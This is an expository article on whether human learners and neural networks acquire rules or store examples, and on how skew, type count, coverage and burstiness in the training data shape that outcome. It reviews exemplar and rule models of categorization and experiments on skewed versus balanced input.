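# How the shape of training data affects whether learners acquire rules or store examples

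## Rules, stored examples, and the shape of training data

People and artificial neural networks that learn from examples can get right answers by finding the rule that generated the examples, by storing the examples and comparing new cases with them, or by combining partial regularities that hold most of the time. Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these methods people use, and machine-learning researchers now ask the same question about their models. The answer depends partly on the learner and partly on the training data: how often each item appears, how many different items there are, which combinations they cover and how their repetitions cluster.

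### One task, three learners

Suppose three learners have seen all 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, each with its sum. The first has acquired the ordinary procedure for addition, which works for numbers of any length. The second looks up each answer in a table of 100 entries. The third uses heuristics. It estimates the sum closely enough to narrow it to two neighbouring numbers, then chooses between them by parity, since the sum is odd only when exactly one of the digits is odd. For 7 + 8, the estimate leaves 14 or 15, and the learner picks 15 because the sum must be odd.

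All three score 100 out of 100. Repeating the same pairs will not separate them, and neither will a new test drawn from those 100 pairs, because all three give the same answer to every question. Levine (2026) similarly explains in *Math for AI safety* that two mechanisms in neural networks can agree throughout the training distribution but disagree beyond it, and that a test from that distribution cannot tell them apart. The data alone never determine what a learner will do with an unseen case. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) attribute what the data leave undetermined to the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some ways of generalizing over others.

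A question outside the training data, such as 27 + 15, can distinguish these learners even though no number of questions inside it could. The learner with the addition procedure answers 42. The learner with the table has no entry for this sum. The learner with heuristics can still use its parity check to tell that the answer is even, but its size estimates stop at 18, so it has to guess among even numbers.

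A bare table is an extreme case, though, since most theories of stored examples also let the learner compare new cases with stored ones. Suppose training leaves out 7 + 8, and the learner averages the answers to the closest stored pairs: 6 + 8 and 7 + 7 (both 14), 8 + 8 and 7 + 9 (both 16). The average is 15, which is correct, so the answer doesn't show that the learner never added. If training leaves out 9 + 9 instead, the closest pairs are 8 + 9 and 9 + 8, and the same learner answers 17. If 9 + 9 is stored, it is the nearest pair to 27 + 15, and the learner answers 18. So an unseen case that sits among familiar ones may reveal very little about how the learner answers, while one at or beyond the edge of the training data can reveal a lot. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, warn for a similar reason against equating successful generalization with any one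 mechanism, because retrieving several separate memories can look the same from outside as using general knowledge.

### Rules, exemplars and heuristics

A **rule** is a compact procedure that gives the right answer for every case in a domain, seen or unseen, using only the features that matter. If half the sums are printed in red ink and half in blue, the rule for addition does not use the colour. An **exemplar** is a stored training example with which the learner compares new cases, and that comparison may well include the ink colour. A **heuristic** is a partial regularity that gives right or nearly right answers on only part of the domain. The size estimates fit this definition. Parity fits slightly less well, because it holds for all whole numbers but gives an answer only where something else has already narrowed the choice to two.

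In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ask the same three-way question about large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Such a model might do arithmetic with a general algorithm, with memorized pairs of questions and answers, or with what the researchers call a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is narrow and pushes the output slightly towards the answers that fit. One might respond whenever both numbers are odd, and another whenever the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180.

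Researchers disagree about how to draw the line between rules and exemplars. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, draw it by how a learner matches a new case to stored knowledge. The rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" is more abstract than any particular animal, since it leaves out size and colour, and an animal either meets its condition or does not. When a learner instead compares the animal with remembered dogs, the memories are as detailed as the new case, and the match comes in degrees. These two differences give four possible combinations. The bare table of sums allows only exact matches to fully specific entries (Hahn and Chater call this a "memory bank"), so it cannot generalize at all. Prototype theories of concepts propose something close to partial matching to an abstraction. In these theories, a category is a list of core features, and a new item needs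 enough of them, though not all.

They also require that the rule play a part in producing the learner's answers, because answers can conform to a rule the learner doesn't use. Planets, for example, move as Newton's laws describe without containing any representation of those laws. Similarly, the learner that averaged its way to 7 + 8 = 15 gave the answer that addition gives without using the rule for addition.

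Other psychologists treat rules and similarity as two ends of a continuum. As Dasgupta and colleagues describe the idea, a learner's place on it depends on how many features the learner uses to tell categories apart. People ordinarily call it following a rule when a judgement rests on one feature or a very few, and overall similarity when it weighs nearly all of them, but neither name fits well in the middle. Bailey (2005), in *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, objects that the two differ in kind, because applying a rule is mainly an operation on the new item, whereas similarity is a relation between that item and another of the same type. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, argues that anyone who proposes a continuum should produce a single mechanism, such as a neural network model, that can handle all of it.

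The continuum is practical because an experimenter can build items with some relevant and some irrelevant features and test how many of them a learner uses. It works less well for addition, where both digits matter to every sum. Counting features cannot distinguish a learner that adds from one that averages over neighbouring examples, because the two differ in what they do with the digits.

### Neural networks and their weights

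A **neural network** is a function built by chaining together simple layers of computation. It has many adjustable numbers, up to trillions, called **weights**. The **loss** is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The usual way to reduce it is **gradient descent**, which repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In symbols, each step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

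This procedure does not specify whether the network should learn rules, store exemplars or use heuristics. Weights that implement addition, the table or a sufficient set of heuristics would all bring the loss on the 100 pairs close to zero. As Levine points out, a large network has astronomically many weight settings that fit the training examples perfectly but give very different outputs on other inputs, and gradient descent has to end up at one of them.

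A **transformer** is the dominant type of network for language. Its layers let each position in the input draw selectively on other positions, so the computation at the "=" sign of a sum can use both numbers before it. A **circuit** is a minimal set of connected components within a network that carries out the computation for a particular task. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys at length. Researchers can use this search, as well as tests on unseen cases, to tell learners apart, and it bears directly on whether a network contains a rule or only behaves as though it did.

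### Four properties of a training distribution

Variability in training data can mean several different things. In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) reviewed research from many fields and found that researchers had repeatedly rediscovered, under different names, that more variable input makes early learning harder and later performance more general. But the studies varied at least four different things, including the number of different examples and the schedule of practice. Nobody had compared the four directly, according to *The role of variability* (2022), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' account of the review. The properties to distinguish when asking whether learners acquire rules or store exemplars are skew, type count, coverage and burstiness.

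**Skew** is how unequal the item frequencies are. In a skewed distribution, a few items make up much of the training data and many items are rare. The standard model is a power law named after the linguist George Zipf, in which the item of rank $r$ (1 for the most common, 2 for the next) has probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. A larger **Zipf exponent** α makes the distribution more skewed, and α = 0 gives the uniform distribution, in which every item is equally frequent.

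In 1,000 random draws from the 100 digit pairs, each pair appears about 10 times if the distribution is uniform. With α = 1, the most common pair has probability 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 1/5.19, so it appears about 193 times. The rarest pair is a hundredth as likely and appears about twice.

| Rank of the pair | Expected draws, α = 0 | Expected draws, α = 1 | Expected draws, α = 2 |
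|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 193 | 612 |
| 2 | 10 | 96 | 153 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 6 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.06 |

At α = 1, the ten most common pairs account for about 56% of the draws and the fifty rarest for about 13%. The many rare items together form the **long tail** of the distribution. Real data often have a long tail. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that an exponent of 1 roughly matches the skew of many natural languages.

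Skew affects a network through the loss, which is an average over training examples. Each pair's weight in that average equals its share of the examples, which is 19.3% for one pair and 0.2% for another. A learner that stored only the ten most common pairs would get about 56% of the training examples right at α = 1, compared with 10% under a uniform distribution.

What counts as an item also matters. The figures above are based on ranking whole pairs. Suppose instead that the two digits are drawn separately, each from a Zipf distribution over the ten digits with α = 1. The most common pair would then appear about 117 times in 1,000 and the rarest about once, and the rare pairs would be exactly those made of rare digits. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) distinguishes the same two cases in simulated languages, applying skew to whole meanings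 in one and to the parts of a meaning in the other.

**Type count** is the number of distinct items a learner has seen. **Token frequency** is the number of times one particular item appears. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) describes usage-based theories of language in which high token frequency keeps an irregular form such as *went* from turning into *goed*, while a pattern with a high type count, which occurs with many different words, extends more readily to new ones.

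Type count can change while skew stays constant. Twenty pairs with 50 repetitions each and 100 pairs with 10 repetitions each are both uniform (α = 0). Likewise, α can stay at 1 while the list shrinks from 100 pairs to 50, in which case the most common pair gets about 222 of the 1,000 draws and the rarest about 4. However, an experimenter who adds types must either accept fewer repetitions of each or enlarge the data set. Skew can also lower the type count by chance. In 1,000 random draws at α = 1, about four of the 100 pairs will on average never appear, whereas under a uniform distribution a missing pair would be rare.

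**Coverage** is the share of possible feature values, or of their combinations, that appears in training. Two training sets can have the same skew, type count and token frequencies, and cover the same share of combinations, but differ in which values they cover. For example, one set might contain all the digit pairs whose first digit is 0 to 4, and another all the pairs with an even sum. Each has 50 pairs, repeated 20 times, and covers half of the possible combinations. But the digits 5 to 9 never appear in first place in the first set, while every digit appears in both places in the second. A learner trained on the even sums has therefore seen 7 in first place and 8 in second place, though never 7 + 8. It may also have learned the heuristic that answers are even, which is right for every training pair and wrong for every pair left out.

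Outside such a small domain, a learner can also have a high type count but poor coverage. For example, an infant who has seen fifty Chihuahuas and no other dogs has a fairly high type count but has seen very little of the range of what dogs look like.

**Burstiness** is the tendency of an item's occurrences to cluster together instead of spreading evenly over time. If 7 + 8 appears 10 times among 1,000 problems, those occurrences can come one in every hundred or all in a row, and skew, type count, token frequency and coverage are the same either way. Chan and colleagues count burstiness among the typical properties of natural data. For example, a name that has just come up in a text is likely to come up again soon. The order makes a large difference for a transformer that reads, say, twenty solved problems at a time before answering the next. If the occurrences of 7 + 8 are a hundred problems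 apart, the network has to produce the answer from its weights, but if they are in a row, the answer is usually already in the input and the network can copy it.

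## How exemplar and rule models explain human category learning

In a typical category-learning experiment, people see shapes, drawings or descriptions one at a time, put each into one of two categories and find out whether they were right. They then classify new items without feedback. Psychologists have turned both exemplar and rule accounts of this task into formal models, which differ in how an item's frequency affects classification. In the leading exemplar model, frequency multiplies a stored item's influence on every new case. In rule models, frequency has a less direct effect, mainly on which rule a learner keeps and which exceptions they remember.

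### The generalized context model

Medin and Schaffer proposed the context model of classification in 1978. Nosofsky extended it in 1986 to items that vary continuously, and the result, the **generalized context model**, is the standard exemplar model. It treats each stored item as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as length or brightness. The model starts with the distance between the new item $i$ and each stored item $j$:

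$$d_{ij} = \Big(\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im} - x_{jm}|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

Here $x_{im}$ is the value of item $i$ on dimension $m$, and $w_m$ is the share of attention the learner gives to that dimension. The exponent $r$ is 1 for features that people easily attend to separately, such as size and colour, so the differences add up. It is 2 for features that people perceive together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, and the formula then gives straight-line distance.

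Distance then becomes similarity, $s_{ij} = \exp(-c\,d_{ij})$. Identical items have a similarity of 1, and a larger $c$ makes similarity fall off faster with distance. The last step turns similarities into a choice. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, weights each stored item by $N_j$, its relative frequency in training:

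$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} N_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{K} \sum_{k \in K} N_k\, s_{ik}}$$

The fraction is the new item's summed similarity to the members of category A divided by its summed similarity to the members of all categories. Showing one item ten times therefore affects the fraction as much as showing ten different items once each, if they are all at the same distance from the new item.

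Suppose that items differ on only one dimension and $c = 1$. Category A has exemplars at 0 and 2, shown 10 times in total, and category B has one exemplar at 5, also shown 10 times. A new item at 3.5 is 1.5 away from the exemplars at 2 and 5, so its similarity to each is about 0.223. It is 3.5 away from the exemplar at 0, so its similarity to that one is about 0.030.

| Showings of A's item at 0 | Showings of A's item at 2 | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Probability of A |
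|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.27 | 2.23 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.49 | 2.23 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.04 | 2.23 | 0.48 |

Every row has the same training items and the same total for each category. Making one item in category A more common either halves the probability of A or raises it by a third, depending on the item. By contrast, a learner who set a cutoff halfway between the closest members of the two categories would set it at 3.5 in all three rows.

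How much the split matters depends on $c$. If $c$ is close to 0, all stored items are about equally similar, and the probability is about 0.5 in every row because each category had 10 showings. If $c$ is very large, A's far item contributes almost nothing, and the three probabilities approach 5/15, 1/11 and 9/19 (about 0.33, 0.09 and 0.47). Only relative frequency matters. Showing every item six times as often multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by six, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

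The attention weights let the model behave much like a rule. If all the attention is on colour, two items of the same colour have a distance of zero however much their shapes differ, so the model sorts by colour alone. Nosofsky and Johansen (2000), in *Exemplar-based accounts of multiple-system phenomena in perceptual categorization*, use shifts of attention like this to explain results that other researchers credit to separate rule or prototype systems. Because exemplar models are this flexible, a good fit by one is weak evidence that people aren't using a rule.

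### Prototypes and the exemplar theorists' reply

In the prototype view, learners compare new items with a category's central tendency. The best-known support for this view is that people often classify a category's prototype very well even though they have never seen it. Stored examples seem unable to explain this.

In a 1977 study by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, people learned which of two clubs a person belonged to from three attributes (age, education and marital status), each coded 1 to 4. A majority of 1s put someone in Club 1, a majority of 2s put them in Club 2, 3s were irrelevant and any 4 meant neither club. The prototypes, 111 and 222, never appeared in training. Afterwards, people classified those two most confidently, but they were surest that they had seen descriptions that appeared often, such as 112. Anderson, Kline and Beasley concluded in 1979 that people had learned about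 both the instances and their more abstract characteristics.

Nosofsky reproduced both patterns using only stored exemplars and one adjustable number. Each attribute on which two descriptions differ multiplies their similarity by about 0.12. The frequent description 112 matches its own stored copy but also differs by only one attribute from 122 and 212, which are frequent members of the other club. The prototype 111 has no stored copy, but it is one attribute away from three frequent members of its own club and two away from every frequent member of the other. Its total similarity to the stored exemplars is therefore much lower (5.5 against 14.9 for 112), while a larger share of that total comes from its own club (86.5% against 78%). The two results are compatible if people judge familiarity by the total and club membership by the share. The model's predictions had rank correlations of 0.95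 with the classification ratings and 0.94 with the recognition ratings. The model was fitted to ratings averaged over people, and Nosofsky notes that individuals may well differ.

The same argument applies to the number of items in a category. In a 1981 experiment by Omohundro, people learned three categories of dot patterns, with 4, 8 and 12 members, all made by distorting prototypes. A week later they had to pick an old pattern out of three. The two new patterns were equally far from the old one, but one was closer to the prototype. As category size rose from 4 to 12, people picked the old pattern less often (58% to 43%) and the new pattern near the prototype more often (28% to 39%), but their accuracy at classifying old patterns rose from 85% to 90%. Omohundro had predicted the recognition results by assuming that people store prototypes and are more likely to do so for large categories.

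A simulation with no prototypes gave similar results, with choices of the old pattern falling from 51% to 45% and classification accuracy rising from 81% to 90%. A pattern near the centre of a category is similar to most of its members, and as the number of members grows, an old pattern's match with its own stored copy makes up less of its total similarity to the category. So people who see more distinct examples can appear to have moved from storing examples to abstracting when, as far as these data can show, they are still storing them.

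Prototype theorists reply that the usual experiments favour exemplars. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018), in *Does practice in category learning increase rule use or exemplar use—or both?*, cite a suggestion by Smith, Murray and Minda that people are more likely to memorize training items when there are only a few and their structure is hard to grasp. Smith and Minda later found that a prototype model did better early in learning and an exemplar model late. They also argued that small sets favour exemplars, presumably because similar members interfere with each other less.

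In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020) taught people to classify types of rock, using large categories and delayed tests, both of which should favour prototypes. The exemplar model still explained the results better. This answers fairly well, at least for rocks, the worry that exemplar models owe their success to small artificial sets, but it leaves open how either model would do against a good rule model.

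### RULEX and COVIS

The simplest rule for items that vary on one dimension is a cutoff. Kalish and Kruschke (1997), in *Decision Boundaries in One-Dimensional Categorization*, tested whether people use one. They had 42 students sort rectangles by length into two overlapping categories. Category A ran from 20 to 80 pixels and category B from 40 to 130. In each block of 180 trials, every A length appeared three times as an A and every B length twice as a B. A rectangle in the overlap was therefore an A 60% of the time, so the best policy is to answer A for everything up to 80 pixels.

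A learner with a single cutoff should switch from A to B at some length, with a little noise around the switch. A learner who weights stored items by frequency should give a mixture of answers throughout the range where the categories overlap. Most participants showed no sign of a single cutoff and none used the best one, while an exemplar-based model could account for the range of individual patterns. Given earlier results, Kalish and Kruschke still thought that a full model would need both rules and exemplars.

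In *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) combine rules and stored examples in one model, RULEX. They propose that people form simple logical rules and remember occasional exceptions to them. The learner first looks for a single feature that sorts every item correctly. If there isn't one, the learner settles for a feature that is right often enough, or tries a combination of features. When the chosen rule fails on an item, the learner may store some or all of that item's features as an exception. To classify a new item, the learner compares it with the stored exceptions and, if none matches, applies the rule. Chance affects which features learners try and which exceptions they store, so two people with identical training can end up with different rules.

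In RULEX, the frequency of items can affect both which rule a learner adopts and which exceptions it stores. If a rule based on one feature sorts six of eight equally frequent items correctly, it is right on 75% of trials. If the two exceptions take up half of the trials, the rule is right only 50% of the time and the learner will probably drop it, but if they take up a tenth, it is right 90% of the time. Frequency also affects storage. If a learner has a 10% chance of storing an exception each time it appears, the chance of having stored it is 19% after two showings and 88% after twenty. Rare exceptions therefore make a rule look good and are also the ones the learner is least likely to know. A stored exception affects only items that match it, whereas in the generalized context model, showing an item more often relative to the others increases its influence on how all similar items are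 classified.

In 1998, Ashby, Alfonso-Reese, Turken and Waldron proposed COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), a model that assigned the two kinds of learning to different parts of the brain. The verbal system, which they place in the prefrontal cortex, tests rules that people can put into words, such as "long lines go in A". The implicit system, in the striatum, slowly links regions of perceptual space to responses. On each trial both systems compute an answer. The model weights each answer by how accurate its system has been, and the stronger one determines the response. Thibaut and colleagues explain that the verbal system dominates at first because people expect such experiments to have a rule and the implicit system has not learned anything yet.

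In a model built this way, frequent items give the implicit system more practice in their region of the space. They also count for more in the running comparison of the two systems, so a rule falls behind the implicit system faster if it fails on one very common item than if it fails on several rare ones.

The best evidence for two separate systems comes from a transfer test. People learn, for example, to press one button for short steep lines and another for long shallow lines, and are then tested on lines that are shorter and steeper, or longer and shallower, than any in training. An implicit system that has linked only the trained regions to responses should fail on these new lines, whereas a verbal rule should still apply. Taylor and colleagues report that Casale and colleagues found in 2012 that people transferred an easily stated rule to an untrained region, but did not transfer what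 they had learned in a task meant to engage the implicit system. Other researchers replicated the failure to transfer in macaques and pigeons.

Researchers disagree about whether the two systems exist, and part of the dispute is over how to tell which one a person is using. *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks* (Donkin, Newell and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 models of performance in a task where people have to combine two dimensions and no simple verbal rule works well. It classed 48% or 89% of participants as combining the dimensions the way the task required, depending on the method of analysis. Estimates of how many people use a strategy should probably carry a wide margin of error.

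Researchers who favor exemplar models and those who favor rule models now mostly expect that people use a mixture of the two. Robert M. Nosofsky's home page lists a 2022 paper with Hu that gives a "mixed exemplar and logical-rule-based account" of how people generalize to distant regions of a category described by a rule.

### Similar examples against a known rule

Stored examples influence how people classify new items even when they have been told a perfect rule, so failing to find a rule can't be the only reason people use examples. Allen and Brooks showed this in 1991. Their participants learned a rule and practised it on eight items, five times each. They then classified new items that each closely resembled one practice item. Under the rule, some new items belonged to the same category as their lookalike and others to the opposite one. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar effects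 in the context of a categorization rule*, compare these misleading items to a bat that looks like a bird. The rule was equally easy to apply to both kinds of item, but people were slower and far less accurate on the misleading ones.

Thibaut and colleagues used this design to find out what strengthens the effect. They gave 190 students a rule for sorting imaginary animals into "Builders" and "Diggers". In one version, a Builder had at least two of three features: six legs, spots and an angular body. A six-legged animal with no spots and a round body was therefore a Digger, but an otherwise identical animal with an angular body was a Builder. Students could see the rule on a sheet of paper throughout. Different groups practised on 8 or 20 animals, with few or many repetitions. The table gives the error rates for new animals that closely resembled a practice animal.

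| Practice | Total trials | Errors on helpful lookalikes | Errors on misleading lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 animals, 5 times each | 40 | 3% | 47% |
| 8 animals, 30 times each | 240 | 8% | 60% |
| 20 animals, 2 times each | 40 | 3% | 25% |
| 20 animals, 12 times each | 240 | 6% | 42% |

Repeating each practice animal more often increased errors on the misleading lookalikes, and spreading the same number of trials over more animals reduced them. The second comparison changes both the number of animals and how often each was repeated. But the group with 20 animals saw each one more often than the first group did (12 times versus 5) and still made slightly fewer of these errors, so the extra animals may have offset the extra repetition. Errors on misleading items were much lower, between 9% and 30%, when the lookalikes differed from the practice animals in their spots instead, which people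 see as a bigger change.

The generalized context model's choice formula cannot explain the effect of repetition by itself. Every animal in a group was equally frequent, so repetition multiplies all the terms in the formula by the same number, which cancels out. Repetition must have some other effect, such as making memories more distinct or giving them more weight against the rule. Thibaut and colleagues suggest that practice strengthens both kinds of knowledge, because people get better at picking out the relevant features and each encounter leaves a stronger memory of the particular animal. This would help reconcile two older predictions, that practice makes rules automatic and that it replaces them with memories.

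The paper's table gives an error rate of 60% on misleading items for one group, although its discussion states that errors on these items never exceeded 50%, the level at which similar examples would control people's answers. People in that group followed resemblance more often than the rule, even though they could read the rule off a sheet of paper. The other groups averaged under 50%, so they must have used the rule much of the time.

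Response times suggest that people used the rule and similarity at the same time. Sixty-eight participants made no errors on misleading items, which would have been very hard without the rule. Yet they took longer on those items than on the helpful ones (1,685 versus 1,422 milliseconds). This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, common in hybrid models, that people rely on similarity only as far as it helps. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes experiments in which people with a perfect rule could not help attending to similarity, even when it caused errors.

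The effect is largest when the items are distinctive. In the original drawings, every animal had its own version of each feature, so no two sets of legs looked alike. When Lacroix, Giguère and Larochelle gave all the animals interchangeable parts, the error rate was only 7% on misleading items, compared with 3% on the matching practice items. The effect was also only about 5 percentage points when the rule was based on a single feature.

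Rouder and Ratcliff review experiments in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006) in which people use rules when items are easy to confuse and exemplars when items are distinct. Remembering an item helps little if the memory matches members of the other category almost as well. They propose that learners start with rules, gradually discover features that tell the items apart, and only then store the items as exemplars. A project summary on Grantome reports a preliminary result that fits this view, in which people used exemplars when there were only a few items and rules when there were several.

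Johansen and Palmeri found that people shifted from rules to exemplars as they learned, but Thibaut and colleagues found no consistent shift. A difference in design may explain this. Johansen and Palmeri's learners had to find their own rules, and the simple ones they tried were imperfect, so they had a reason to abandon them. Thibaut and colleagues gave their students a rule that always worked.

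### Differences between people

People also differ in what they learn from identical training. McDaniel and colleagues taught participants to predict one quantity from another when the relation between them was V-shaped. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) repeated the task with a story about a Martian organism. Training inputs lay between 80 and 120, on either side of the point of the V, and no correct answer was higher than about 51. The test included inputs as low as 50 and as high as 150, where the correct answer was about 119.

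People who had learned the V predicted larger outputs the further an input was from the training range. Others did well inside that range but gave flat predictions outside it, close to the values they had seen. A third group continued the pattern as a zigzag, which fits the training data just as well as a V. Herzog and Goldwater counted both the V and zigzag groups as rule learners, which gave 28 rule learners and 43 exemplar learners.

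Letter strings give a simpler test. In an example from *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), learners learn that "blasimark" is an animal and "spaksvot" is a plant, following the rule that animals end in "k" and plants in "t". Someone who memorized the strings tends to call "blasimart" an animal, while someone who found the rule calls it a plant. Little and McDaniel (2014), in *Individual differences in category learning*, compared such answers with response times and people's descriptions of their own strategy, and found evidence of two distinct approaches. Researchers have since adapted this kind of test for neural networks.

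Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five tests of strategy and three of working memory to see whether people's learning strategies carry over between tasks. Results on the V-shaped function correlated at 0.40 with those on a shape task and at 0.32 with those on letter strings, though one of the five strategy tests fitted poorly with the rest. A statistical analysis separated strategy from working memory, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.03). McDaniel and colleagues had earlier found that rule learners had better working memory, so it is still unclear whether the two are related.

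"Exemplar learner" may not be quite the right name, however. When Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 of the participants about the shape task, 39 said they had looked for a rule, and 17 of those had not found one. For letter strings, 19 of 44 had looked for a rule without finding one. Some of the people these tests class as exemplar learners seem to have memorized items because they could not find a rule, and different training items might have led them to it.

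The order of the items can affect what people learn, though apparently only for some people. Goldwater and colleagues used categories that people could learn either from colour patterns or from a spatial relation between the parts. For half of the participants, consecutive items came from the same category 75% of the time, and for the other half 25% of the time. Participants classed as rule learners on the letter-string task found the spatial relation when items from the same category came in runs, but relied on colour when the category usually changed from one item to the next. The exemplar learners relied on colour in both conditions.

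## Skewed and even input in experiments with people

In most experiments on category learning, people see every training item equally often. Everyday experience is much more skewed. A child may see the family dog hundreds of times and most other dogs once. When researchers compare skewed with even training, frequency seems to affect how far people extend a category or a grammatical pattern, but the effects are mostly small, and some studies find opposite effects.

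### Where the most common example sits

Carvalho, Chen and Yu (2021), in *The distributional properties of exemplars affect category learning and generalization*, asked whether it matters which member of a category appears most often. They drew flowers that changed in 21 small steps along one feature, for example from a diamond-shaped centre to a round one. Five flowers at one end (1 to 5) formed category A and five at the other end (17 to 21) formed category B. Students saw each category 60 times. Every B flower appeared 12 times, while one A flower appeared 40 times and the other four appeared 5 times each. In the three versions of the task, the common A flower was at the category's outer edge (flower 1), in its middle (flower 3) or at the edge nearest category B (flower 5). Each of the 80 students in the analysis learned all three versions, each with a different-looking set of flowers.

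The students then classified all 21 flowers without feedback. Each student's boundary was the midpoint between the highest-numbered flower they called A and the lowest-numbered flower they called B. A higher boundary means a broader category A. The average boundary was 11.26 when the common flower was at the outer edge, 10.58 when it was in the middle and 11.96 when it was nearest category B.

A learner with a cutoff halfway between the closest members of the two categories would put the boundary at 11 in all three versions. The generalized context model, in which frequency multiplies a stored item's influence, predicts that A will be narrowest when its common flower is farthest from B. With $c = 0.5$, the model puts the boundaries at 10.47, 10.87 and 11.51, and their order is the same for any positive $c$. But the students' category A was narrowest when the common flower was in the middle.

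A learner who remembered only the average and the spread of each category would get the order right. Moving the common flower from the middle to either edge raises the standard deviation of the A flowers from 0.91 steps to 1.34, because the rare flowers are then farther from the average. The last column of the table gives the result if this learner puts the boundary where a flower is the same number of standard deviations from both averages.

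| Position of the common flower | Students' boundary | Exemplar similarity ($c = 0.5$) | Average and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer edge | 11.26 | 10.47 | 10.20 |
| Middle | 10.58 | 10.87 | 9.28 |
| Nearest category B | 11.96 | 11.51 | 11.39 |

These boundaries are all too low, so this is not a full model of the students. But it is close to one of Carvalho and colleagues' suggestions, that skewed input makes a category seem more variable. Their main proposal is that people are biased towards bell-shaped categories centred on the middle of what they have seen, and that frequent items near an edge widen the bell. They also think exemplar models could explain the results if their similarity calculations accounted for the order of the items as well as their frequency.

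The evidence against the standard exemplar model is fairly weak, because it depends on the difference between the outer-edge and middle versions, which was only marginally significant (p = .062). The measure is also sensitive to single answers. A student who labels flowers 1 to 10 "A" and the rest "B" has a boundary of 10.5, but one stray "A" for flower 20 would move it to 15.5.

The same difference appeared in Experiment 2 (p = .031), which tested 108 adults online, each of whom saw only one version. The common flower accounted for 28 or 32 of the 40 showings in each category. The boundary was 10.03 when the common flower was at the outer edge, 9.51 when it was in the middle and 11.25 when it was nearest B. The steeper ratio had no detectable effect. A further group saw all the flowers in both categories equally often, and their boundary was 11.12. Uniform input therefore gave a broader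 category than input with a peak in the middle. But symmetry alone would put the uniform group's boundary at 11, so it may be more accurate to say that a peak in the middle narrows a category than that uniform input broadens one.

In Experiment 3, another 121 adults learned only category A, from flowers 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, then judged whether each of the 21 flowers was an A. The range they accepted was 10.0 steps wide with the peak in the middle, 10.4 with the peak at flower 7, 12.5 with the peak at flower 15 and 13.4 with uniform input. Without a category B, the two groups with a peak at an edge were mirror images of each other and should have accepted ranges of about the same width. Their ranges differed by about 2.1 steps, while the narrower of the two was only about 0.4 steps wider than the middle-peaked group's, so either the flowers did not look evenly spaced or the measure is noisy.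 In both follow-up experiments, the researchers recruited the uniform group after the others, at a reviewer's suggestion, instead of assigning people to it at random.

Even a reliable difference in how broadly people generalize would not show that they had learned a rule. Someone who puts flowers 1 to 12 in category A might be using a cutoff, comparing each flower with stored examples, or judging its distance from an average.

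### Learning a new sentence pattern

Linguists call a sentence pattern with its own meaning a construction. For example, "she baked him a cake" implies that he is meant to receive the cake, although the verb *bake* doesn't mean giving. Experiments on constructions can test more directly whether learners have learned something general, because the test can use verbs that never appeared in training.

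In *Fast mapping between a phrasal form and meaning* (2005), Casenhiser and Goldberg showed 5- to 7-year-olds short films of things appearing in various ways. Each film came with a sentence that named the thing, then the place, and ended with a made-up verb, an order that English does not use. The children could then match new sentences of this kind to new scenes of appearance, and they seemed to do better if one verb had been much more common than the others in training. *Balanced vs. Skewed Input in L2 Argument Construction Learning* (Kaleta, 2026) describes the design of this study and related ones with adults. In the skewed condition, half of the sentences used the same verb; in the balanced condition, all verbs were equally common. Learners with skewed input did best, followed by those with balanced input and then those with no training. The usual explanation is that the common verb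 makes the pattern familiar, and learners then extend it to other verbs by analogy.

Most later studies with second-language learners did not find this advantage for skewed input. FORRT's page on *Fast mapping between a phrasal form and meaning* lists one replication, by Nakamura in 2012, and marks it as failed because skewed input did not significantly improve comprehension. Year and Gordon taught Korean children two English constructions and found no significant difference between skewed and balanced input. In two studies of Thai speakers, one on an English construction and one on Esperanto, the results favoured balanced input.

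Balanced input also worked better in Kaleta's own replication. She assigned 80 Polish students of English to four groups of 20. In the balanced group, the five verbs appeared 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times in eight sentences. In the two skewed groups, they appeared 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. The most frequent verb was paired with things appearing as if by magic in one skewed group and with things moving into view in the other. Everyone then answered seven two-choice questions about sentences with new verbs.

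| Training | Average correct out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.0 |
| Skewed, common verb with magical appearances | 3.7 |
| Skewed, common verb with movement into view | 3.9 |
| None | 2.9 |

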